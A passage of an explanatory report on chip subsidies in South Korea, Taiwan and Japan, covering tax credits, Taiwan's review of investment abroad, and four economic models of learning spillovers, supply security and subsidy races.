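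Local people object to new transmission towers and worry about the water supply, and landowners are disputing compensation. Environmental campaigners said that more than half of the landowners at Samsung's site had refused LH's offers. LH disputed this, but its own manager said that 43% had accepted and the rest had asked for a ruling on a higher price, according to Ko (2026), in *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*. The campaigners were therefore right that more than half had refused. LH also said that it had completed or nearly completed the procedure for 99% of the private land, but this is weak evidence of consent because the state can take land from owners who refuse.

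Public help with infrastructure probably has higher additionality than the tax credits. Samsung can't approve its own power lines through other towns or force landowners to sell. If a fab is delayed because it lacks power, a bigger tax credit won't help it open sooner. But Samsung and SK hynix don't necessarily need the state's money as well as its legal powers, because they could afford to pay for much of the infrastructure that serves them.

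The new fabs may also open at a bad time. S&P expects the boom to last through 2027, but it is unclear whether demand will keep up with the extra supply after that. If it doesn't, prices will fall and customers will receive much of the benefit of the subsidies. South Korea also supports two memory exporters that compete with each other, which weakens the case for subsidies as a way to shift profits.

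### Taiwan's Article 10-2

In Taiwan, Article 10-2 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, often called the Taiwanese chips act, gives a tax credit of 25% for "forward-looking innovative" research and only 5% for equipment used in advanced manufacturing. The official text, the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), doesn't restrict the credits to chipmakers, but few other companies are likely to qualify.

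An applicant must spend at least NT$6 billion a year, and at least 6% of its net revenue, on research. It must also hold a key position in an international supply chain, meaning it has significant influence over some stage of a chain that spans two or more countries, according to KPMG's *e-Tax alert 186* (2023). To claim the equipment credit as well, it must buy at least NT$10 billion of qualifying equipment, under the draft rules described in *台版晶片法補貼門檻定案 2024年正式適用*. Those rules exclude research that only improves existing products or processes. A company with a serious environmental, labour or food-safety violation in the past three years can't claim either credit.

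A company in Taiwan that spent NT$20 billion on qualifying research and NT$100 billion on equipment would earn a tax credit of NT$5 billion on each. At South Korea's 20% rate, it would earn NT$20 billion for the equipment alone.

Neither credit can exceed 30% of the company's income tax for the year, and all its investment credits together can't exceed 50%. The minimum effective tax rate may be the tighter limit in practice. Since 2024 a company has generally needed a rate of at least 15% after credits to qualify, up from 12% in 2023. Taiwan's corporate tax rate is 20%, so a company taxed at the full rate can use credits to cut its tax by at most a quarter. The statute ties the change to the OECD's global minimum tax. A minimum tax shared by many countries would limit how far governments can outbid one another with tax credits, though they could still switch to grants.

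Few companies use the scheme. Four applied in 2024, reportedly including TSMC and the chip designer MediaTek, according to TrendForce's *Four Semiconductor Applicants for Taiwan’s Chip Act Tax Incentives* (2024). Five applied in 2026, and the ministry keeps their names confidential, according to 中央社's *台版晶片法租稅優惠邁入第3年 經部：今年共5家申請* (2026). The credits run to the end of 2029, like the statute's other tax incentives.

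The credits can still cost a lot when only a few large companies use them. In 2025 the authorities approved a record NT$49.25 billion of research credits under the whole statute, 66% more than a year earlier, according to 中央社's *財部：去年研發支出抵減稅額近492.5億元創新高* (2026). The research spending behind those claims fell by 25%, to NT$254 billion. The credits therefore averaged about 19% of spending, above the 15% maximum of the ordinary research credit, so a good part of the money probably went to users of Article 10-2. The fall in spending is hard to interpret because approvals lag behind it, but the subsidy per dollar of research rose, and there is no sign yet of more research in these totals.

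### Permission to invest abroad

Taiwan can also influence chipmakers at almost no cost, because companies need the economy ministry's approval for large investments abroad. In July 2026 the ministry's investment review department let TSMC put another $20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary for fabs and advanced packaging plants. This was the subsidiary's sixth approval and brought the total to $44 billion, according to 中央社's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026).

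Taiwan's legislature revised the rules on overseas investment in April 2025 to stop key technology from leaking abroad, according to EY's tax briefing *安永稅務剖析* (2025). The legislature left the cabinet to decide when the revised article would take effect.

The review lets Taiwan block or delay plants that other governments want to attract, so it has less need to outbid their subsidies. That may help to explain why it can offer so little for equipment. Six approvals for Arizona suggest that it has not used this power to keep TSMC at home, although the need for approval may have influenced what TSMC asked for.

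### Were the governments matching one another?

Officials in South Korea and Taiwan said they were responding to foreign subsidies. Goodwin describes the March 2023 K-Chips amendment as a response to the American CHIPS and Science Act. Taiwan's economy ministry argued that the island had to "keep pace" with incentives in the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan Legislature adopts amendment to Statute for Industrial Innovation by three readings* (2023). But a ministry that wants a tax break has good reason to mention rivals, so the governments' actions are better evidence of their motives than these statements.

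Korean business groups used foreign rates to press for larger tax credits. In December 2022, when parliament raised the plant credit to 8%, Yoo Hwan-ik of the Federation of Korean Industries complained that the United States and Taiwan offered 25%. Yoo also cited Japan's grant for TSMC's first Kumamoto plant, Moon reports in *US and Taiwan Cut Semiconductor Tax by 25%*.

The comparison with Taiwan was false. Yoo said the Taiwanese bill gave 25% for both research and equipment, but it gave 25% for research and 5% for equipment. The 5% rate was already in the cabinet's version of the bill, which legislators passed two weeks after Yoo's complaint, according to KPMG's *e-Tax alert 184* (2023). South Korea's 8% for plant was already higher than the closest Taiwanese rate. The American figure was a fair comparison, because that credit did apply to chip plants.

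South Korea nearly doubled its rate three months later. It is impossible to tell whether the mistaken figure contributed, because the American credit was reason enough and South Korea's ruling party had already wanted a 20% rate in 2022. The opposition had proposed 10%. The 20% rate that became law in 2025 was therefore both an old domestic proposal and a response to foreign subsidies.

Taiwan's legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation in April 2025, less than two months after the Korean vote for 20%, but left the equipment credit at 5%. This suggests that Taiwan was not trying hard to match South Korea's subsidies for plant. Korean chipmakers, for their part, did not win every concession they justified by pointing to Taiwan. They wanted an exemption from the 52-hour limit on the working week and noted that Taiwan had allowed flexible hours since 2017, but Financial News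 (2025) reported that the parties had agreed to drop the exemption from the Semiconductor Special Act.

The United States seems to have influenced South Korea more than Taiwan did. In August 2026 the Korean government proposed a tax credit for each unit that companies make and sell at home, in chips and five other industries. The press called it a Korean version of the American Inflation Reduction Act (박, *'한국판 IRA' 시동…반도체·로봇·배터리 등 생산기업에 세제 혜택*, 2026). Companies couldn't combine it with the investment credit, and the government hadn't decided which chips would qualify. Industry welcomed the plan but regretted the lack of cash refunds and the exclusion of exports, according to 이데일리's *반도체·배터리 업계…"국내생산촉진세제 환영하나 직접지원 제외 아쉽"* (2026). Samsung and SK hynix sell most of their memory abroad, so even if memory qualifies, the new credit may be worth less to them than the existing investment credit.

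## What models fitted to data say about chip subsidies

Even if Japan, South Korea and Taiwan weren't closely matching one another, each government's subsidies could still help or harm the others' chipmakers. In theory, the direction depends on how quickly costs fall with experience, who else learns from that experience and how likely trade is to break down. Four recent studies estimate parts of this, though none simulates a subsidy race between the three.

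### Three ways to measure support

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) measured government support in three ways, starting with the historical record. In the 1950s Japan's trade ministry decided which companies could license foreign chip technology, and it forced changes that favoured the Japanese side in 40% of the agreements it reviewed. South Korea's government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. Taiwan's government built a pilot plant with help from the American company RCA and later spun off firms including TSMC. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. That makes it hard to say how much of the success was due to subsidies.

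Researchers used software to pick out industrial policies from 2010 to 2022 in the text of Global Trade Alert, a database of government measures that affect foreign companies. They then checked by hand which policies concerned chips and estimated what each one cost. They found 58 chip policies in 17 countries, but none in Taiwan. Japan's three main packages come to about $15 billion. South Korea spent the most relative to the size of its economy, at $51 per $1,000 of average annual GDP, compared with $42 in China.

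The Korean and Taiwanese results are both doubtful. More than 90% of the Korean total comes from the $72 billion entered for the Korean New Deal, a broad plan for digital and green investment, so it may include money that had little to do with chips. Taiwan's total is zero partly because the database records new measures rather than tax breaks already in force, and because the period ends before Taiwan's 25% research credit took effect. An OECD study covering 2014 to 2018, which Goldberg and colleagues cite, did identify Taiwan as a major supporter of its chipmakers.

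Their third method infers subsidies from prices, using 17,089 responses to a survey of companies that bought wafers from foundries between 2004 and 2019. They estimated each country's cost per wafer from these prices, removed the effects of wages, product quality, experience and world input prices, and treated any remaining difference between countries as a subsidy. After these adjustments, costs were 6.8% lower in Japan than in Taiwan, 6.6% lower in South Korea and 6.3% lower in China, so China doesn't stand out.

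These gaps may not be subsidies, because cheaper electricity or better management could also produce them. The survey identifies each foundry only by country, so the model treats each country as a single company. It also leaves out memory chips, South Korea's main strength. The ranking is unstable too. Europe had the second-largest gap of six in the slides for Goldberg (2025), *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, but the second-smallest four months later.

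### Know-how that crosses borders

The same model estimates learning by doing, including cross-border spillovers, which are benefits such as know-how that firms gain from production in another country. In the February 2026 version, a foundry's unit cost falls by 22.3% each time its experience doubles. Each wafer the foundry has made with the same technology adds 1 unit of experience, each wafer it has made with another technology adds 0.18, and each wafer foreign foundries have made with the same technology adds 0.14.

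Each foreign wafer adds little to a foundry's experience, but there are a lot of them. Suppose a foundry has made 10 million wafers with one technology and foreign foundries have made 90 million. Leaving aside its other technologies, its experience is 10 million from its own output plus 12.6 million from abroad. Doubling its own past output would cut its unit cost by about an eighth. If the foreign foundries doubled theirs, its unit cost would fall by about 15%, even if it made no more wafers itself.

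The evidence for these spillovers comes largely from latecomers' prices. At 90nm, Taiwanese and Japanese foundries started with high prices that fell quickly. Chinese foundries entered later at much lower prices, which then fell slowly. Goldberg and colleagues infer that the Chinese foundries had learned from the leaders, and they see similar patterns in other latecomer countries.

Temporary subsidies for new producers would also lead to low entry prices, and the model can only adjust for subsidies that stay constant over time. The researchers say they can't rule out temporary subsidies in China, but they doubt them because the pattern of low entry prices is so widespread. Many governments help new producers, though, so this is only partly reassuring. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), which summarizes the paper's first version, says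 that support has historically been greatest when a country's industry is getting started.

The estimated learning rate has also changed a lot. Goldberg and colleagues first put it at about 8%, using prices up to 2015 and including foreign experience. It was 44% in Goldberg's later slides and half that in the next version.

| Version | Price data | Same technology only | Plus the foundry's other technologies | Plus foreign foundries |
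|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2004–2015 | 3.4% | 4.7% | about 8% |
| October 2025 | 2004–2019 | 10% | 12% | 44% |
| February 2026 | 2004–2019 | 4.5% | 12.4% | 22.3% |

*Fall in unit cost for each doubling of experience, depending on what counts as experience.*

Including foreign experience raises the estimate in every version, so there is better evidence that spillovers exist than for their size. Economists dispute how chipmakers compete, but assuming price competition instead of quantity competition barely changes the result, giving 22.9%. However, Goldberg and colleagues now describe the paper as a study of measurement in the abstract on the website of its publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), and no longer mention learning rates or spillovers there. The February 2026 text still reports both, but the 22% figure is best regarded as provisional.

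Even fast learning doesn't justify a subsidy by itself. A foundry that expects to learn already has a reason to cut prices to win more orders. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that if foundries had ignored this incentive, the typical price would have been 9.1% higher in Taiwan and 2.2% higher in Japan. The stronger case for subsidies rests on benefits the foundry doesn't receive, some of which go to foreign competitors.

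Those benefits depend on companies continuing to share what they know. For example, TSMC may help the equipment maker ASML improve a machine that ASML then sells to other foundries. Export controls or a decision to keep technology secret could stop that. But if spillovers are strong, the researchers argue, a subsidy race might become a "race to the top". They plan to test this by simulating two governments that both subsidise, but had not done so in the February 2026 version of the paper. Their data end before 3nm and 2nm production began, so they can't show how much Rapidus will learn from TSMC's experience at 2nm.

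### What a fab at home is worth

Security is a different reason to subsidise, and Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, tries to put a value on it. The model covers foundries that make advanced chips, and events happen in this order:

1. Foundries spend on research to move ahead by one process node. Followers pay less than the leader because they can learn from it.
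2. Foundries choose where to build capacity and how much, taking account of local costs and subsidies.
3. Trade either continues or breaks down. If it continues, foundries can ship chips anywhere. If it breaks down, they can sell only in places where they have fabs.

A low risk of disruption justifies only a low subsidy because the chips from a subsidised fab normally go to buyers worldwide. Miao estimates that the United States accounts for 25% of demand for advanced chips. Suppose extra American capacity is worth $100 to the buyers who can use it. While trade continues, American buyers get about $25 of that benefit, though American taxpayers pay the whole subsidy. If trade breaks down, American buyers get all $100. Their expected benefit is therefore $25 with no risk of disruption, $40 with a 20% risk and about $51 with a 35% risk. This example understates the effect of risk, since chips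 would be worth more in a shortage.

Miao also estimates that capacity costs 7.5% more to build in the United States than in East Asia, and that followers pay 22% of the leader's research cost for the same advance. In simulations with technology held fixed and a 20% risk, the best American subsidy is 9.4% of investment if two companies make the chips and 19.7% if only one does. A monopolist holds back more capacity, so a subsidy has more to correct.

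When Miao's model also lets subsidies affect research, a 25% subsidy is the best choice if the risk of disruption is 35%. That is the subsidy rate in the American CHIPS Act, and it raises American welfare by 6% in the model. Faster innovation accounts for only 15% of that gain. The 35% is the risk that would justify a 25% subsidy, not a forecast, so a government that thinks disruption is less likely should offer a smaller subsidy.

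With a 20% risk of a breakdown in trade, a 25% American subsidy also raises consumer welfare in other countries by 4.6%, mostly through faster innovation. That is an average over good and bad outcomes, and if trade does break down, buyers in those countries lose because some of the capacity they relied on has moved to the United States.

These percentages don't apply to Japan. Japan buys a smaller share of the world's advanced chips than the United States does, so more of the benefit from a Japanese fab would go abroad in normal times. In the model, local fabs also keep running when trade stops, which is optimistic for plants that depend on foreign machines. Miao's focus on consumers makes the results less useful for South Korea and Taiwan, which sell most of their chips abroad.

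Miao's industry data are discouraging for Rapidus. They show no new entrants in advanced chipmaking, and companies that dropped out rarely returned. Companies also rarely skipped generations, and the model doesn't allow it. In the model, subsidies therefore do little to help a company that starts far behind.

### When many countries subsidise at once

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026) simulate subsidies in many countries together. Records of subsidy spending are patchy, so they used data for 2023–24 to estimate how spending relates to the number of subsidy measures, then applied that relationship to counts from earlier years. They estimate that subsidies in strategic sectors, which include chips, robots and biotechnology, rose from about 0.5% of value added worldwide in 2015 to 1.8%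 in 2023.

In a model of world trade where an industry becomes more productive as it expands, China's subsidy increase alone raises its exports in strategic sectors by about 12%. The European Union's or the United States' increase alone raises that economy's exports in those sectors by about 2%. When every country's subsidies rise together, China's electronics exports grow by around 20%, while European and American electronics exports fall by up to 7%. Removing economies of scale from the model would roughly halve China's export gain in strategic sectors.

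The combined subsidies also make the world poorer overall. Real wages rise on average, but by less than the subsidies cost taxpayers. In this model, a well-chosen subsidy can increase world income by expanding industries with strong economies of scale. Governments tended to favour such industries, but did not target them accurately enough for the gains to cover the cost.

This is indirect evidence about East Asian chips. Rotunno and colleagues count grants and state aid but not tax credits, so they miss most of the support that South Korea and Taiwan give. Their model has only 20 sectors, too few to separate a foundry from a memory maker. It also takes the subsidies as given, so it shows what happens when many governments subsidise at once but not whether they were responding to one another.

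Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Trade Wars and Industrial Policy Competitions*, used a similar model of the United States, China and other major economies and reached a more favourable result. In their model, the best uniform subsidy for the high-tech sectors in China's "Made in China 2025" plan is 7.96% of sales. It raises welfare by 2.47% in China and by 0.44% in the United States, where companies get cheaper inputs. If the two countries compete using tariffs alone, both lose. If the United States can subsidise too, it chooses a rate of 9.59% and a lower tariff, and gains 0.26% even after China retaliates with its own tariffs. If a global planner sets the subsidies, every country gains.

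The two studies probably disagree mainly because Ju and colleagues calculate ideal subsidies, while Rotunno and colleagues estimate the effects of subsidies that governments introduced. The studies also use different estimates of economies of scale. When Ju and colleagues modelled the direct subsidies that Chinese firms had received, the effects were in the same direction but much smaller. They do not estimate the effects of any Japanese, Korean or Taiwanese chip programme, and their high-tech sectors include ships and farm machinery. Their results show that competition in subsidies can leave a country better off if governments choose the right sectors and rates, which they may well fail to do.

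### Helping neighbours or taking their business

| Study | How a subsidy helps other countries | How it hurts them | Period of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and colleagues | Shared know-how and cheaper chips | Foreign foundries lose orders | 2004–2019 |
| Miao | More capacity while trade continues, and faster innovation | Less local capacity if trade breaks down | Before late 2024 |
| Rotunno and colleagues | Cheaper inputs | Rival industries shrink and become less productive | 2015 economy, subsidies to 2023 |
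| Ju and colleagues | Cheaper inputs | Rival industries lose scale | 2017 |

A foreign subsidy is most likely to help a country that buys the subsidised product and to hurt one that makes it. Japan does both, so cheaper Korean or Taiwanese chips would help its carmakers and electronics companies but hurt Rapidus. South Korea and Taiwan have more to lose as producers. Economies of scale make that loss worse, because a foundry or industry that loses orders also becomes less productive.

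One country's subsidies can also help others by spreading know-how, which could make up for their lost orders if the spillovers are as large as the latest estimate. But the two trade models leave out these spillovers, and Goldberg and colleagues have not yet compared their value with the lost business. The risk of disruption adds to the possible harm because it means a country loses more when its capacity moves abroad.

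The two trade models also can't test whether a subsidy race wastes rents, because they assume perfect competition, in which companies earn no rents for governments to shift. The other two models allow for market power, but neither simulates rival governments.

Most of the data also predate the AI boom. Miao estimated each country's share of demand partly from shipments of personal computers, smartphones and tablets, which would understate demand from the data centres that now buy so many advanced chips. While rival fabs have more orders than they can fill, a newly subsidised plant takes little business from them. That could change if demand weakens before the new plants open.
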